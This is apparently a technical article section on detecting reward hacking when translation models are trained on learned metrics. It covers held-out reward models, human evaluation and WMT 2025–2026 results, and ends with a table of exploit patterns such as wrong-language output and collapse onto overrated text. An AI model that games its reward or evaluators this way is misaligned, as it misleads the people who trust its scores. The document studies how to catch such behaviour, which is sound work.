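A second reward model can check the first if training never uses it. When the first model's scores keep rising but the second's stop rising, the policy is probably fitting errors in the first model that the second doesn't share. In summarisation, even reward models that were pretrained separately missed some of the same faults. Independent models are even harder to find in translation, where most learned metrics are built on similar networks and trained on the same WMT ratings. COMET and BLEURT have different encoders, yet Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two metrics' scores on individual translations.

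### Asking people

Blind human evaluation is the only one of these tests that measures quality directly. In its simplest form, raters see a source text with the two models' translations in random order and choose the better one. MQM takes longer but separates the kinds of error, which is useful when a gain in one kind offsets a loss in another. In the Gemini experiment, the translations selected using MetricX had fewer style errors but more accuracy errors, a difference that a simple preference test could have missed.

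The test needs enough comparisons to detect a real difference. If 200 comparisons produce 80 ties, a split of 72 to 48 or wider among the rest would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A closer split would be inconclusive, so a result of "no significant difference" from 50 sentences is weak evidence that a change was harmless.

Raters also disagree with each other. In the WMT 2025 evaluation, the correlation between two raters scoring the same translations ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for English to Chinese. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), ten annotators majoring in English each scored 651 translations out of 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Repeated scores from Tencent's automatic judge varied by only 3.3 points, but consistent scores can still be biased. Having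 the same rater score both versions of a passage, as in the Gemini experiment, removes the effect of differences in strictness between raters.

Error counts also give no credit for an unusually good translation. When an experienced researcher re-examined 40 of the English–Serbian documents for Kocmi and colleagues, she also marked passages that departed from the source wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. The system with the most of these passages, at 5.7% of its words, ranked in the middle officially and made many grammatical errors. Marking both errors and such passages would show whether a model that has drifted from the reference writes better prose, makes more mistakes, or both.

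Separate ratings for adequacy and fluency also help. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's tests of metrics give more weight to adequacy, so a metric can rank well partly because it also favours adequacy. If training improves adequacy at the expense of fluency, two sound metrics may move in opposite directions. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the two qualities of its translation model's output separately. It had stopped relying on xCOMET and MetricX because they no longer correlated well with human ratings.

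### Tuned systems at WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT's 2025 contest is the largest public comparison of automatic and human rankings that included a system known to have been trained on metrics. The organisers first ranked the systems with AutoRank, which for most languages averaged MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and ratings from two language models. Shy-hunyuan-MT, from Tencent's Hunyuan family, came first in AutoRank for every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its GRPO training used a larger version of xCOMET and ratings from DeepSeek V3, which was given the same kind of prompt as AutoRank's language models.

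Human raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT lower than AutoRank did. Excluding human translations, it was in the top group in only three of the 16 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in 14. The table shows five pairs in which AutoRank ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. A range means that the human ratings did not clearly separate it from the systems ranked next to it.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score |
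|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the metric-based training explains the difference, and they saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose outputs. Averaging five evaluators didn't prevent this, probably because several were closely related to the training rewards. The system still won in 10 language pairs among entrants that followed WMT's restrictions on training. The ranking didn't include a version from before GRPO, so it can't show whether the training made the system's translations worse or improved them by less than the metrics indicated.

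The Arabic score seems to reflect output in the wrong language. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that Kocmi and colleagues expect QE metrics to overlook. Overlap metrics had a mixed record. The organisers ranked systems for Bhojpuri and Maasai by chrF++ alone. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT near the bottom for Bhojpuri, as human evaluators did, but first for Maasai, where human evaluators placed it sixth.

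In 2025, AutoRank also determined which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair, so a system that scored well on the metrics could take another's place in the human evaluation. WMT (2026) announced that human raters would rate every submitted system except obvious outliers the following year, and would compare translations side by side.

The 2026 evaluation of metrics again favoured overlap metrics over the older learned ones. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reproduces these averages over eight translation directions. The last column shows how well each metric correlates with human judgements of the differences between translations of the same passage.

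| Evaluator | Ranking systems | Comparing translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted to rate translations | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

CometKiwi-22, a popular training reward, did worst in both columns. The chrF and spBLEU results may not carry over to ordinary test sets, because WMT (2026) built its references from machine translations that people had corrected or an automatic process had selected. Such references probably share more wording with the competing systems' output than translations written from scratch would. Even so, two years of results make it unwise to dismiss a fall in overlap scores just because a learned metric rose.

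### From a pattern to the next test

The diagnoses below are starting points, since each pattern can have more than one cause.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises and length, copying or wrong-language output jumps | The model exploits a fault in the reward | Read the affected outputs and plant the same error in good translations |
| One output or ending appears for many different sources | Collapse onto text that the reward overrates | Score that text against unrelated sources |
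| BLEU falls, but unrelated learned metrics and a pairwise judge improve | Mostly rewording, if the evaluators don't share a fault | Reworded references, then MQM |
| BLEU falls, and only the reward and its close relatives improve | Metric interference | Read the sentences with the widest gaps, then ask people to compare the models |
| Held-out scores of every kind rise and later fall while the reward climbs | Training has passed its best point | Blind comparison of the best checkpoint with the last one |
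| Reward barely moves while BLEU falls and KL divergence is large | Unstable training, or drift that the reward doesn't direct | Repeat with other random seeds and a more stable algorithm |
| BLEU holds steady but the reward rises quickly | Real improvement, or an exploit that overlap doesn't detect | Planted errors and human ratings |

The 2023 PPO result comes closest to the sixth pattern, with a reward gain of 0.7 points and a BLEU loss of nearly eight, although Gulcehre and colleagues didn't publish the KL divergence. Several kinds of data from the same run would have helped to decide between damage and rewording:

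- **Output lengths and the four n-gram precisions.** Together they would have shown whether repetition or missing text could explain the fall.
- **Twenty random translations.** Any gross failure common enough to cause the fall alone would almost certainly have appeared among them.
- **The KL divergence.** If the reward's standard deviation was about 6 points, an efficient optimiser could have gained 0.7 points with a divergence of only about 0.007. A value of even 1 would have meant that almost none of the movement served the reward.
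- **Reward and BLEU at every checkpoint, for several random seeds.** A sudden drop in some runs would point to instability, and a steady decline in all of them to a consistent effect of the reward.
- **BLEURT and COMET scores for the same translations.** A large fall in both would have been hard to explain as rewording.
- **BLEU against reworded references.** A much smaller loss there would have supported the harmless reading.
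- **Blind human ratings of the PPO model.** The team already had people rating ReST's translations and could have added PPO's to the same test.
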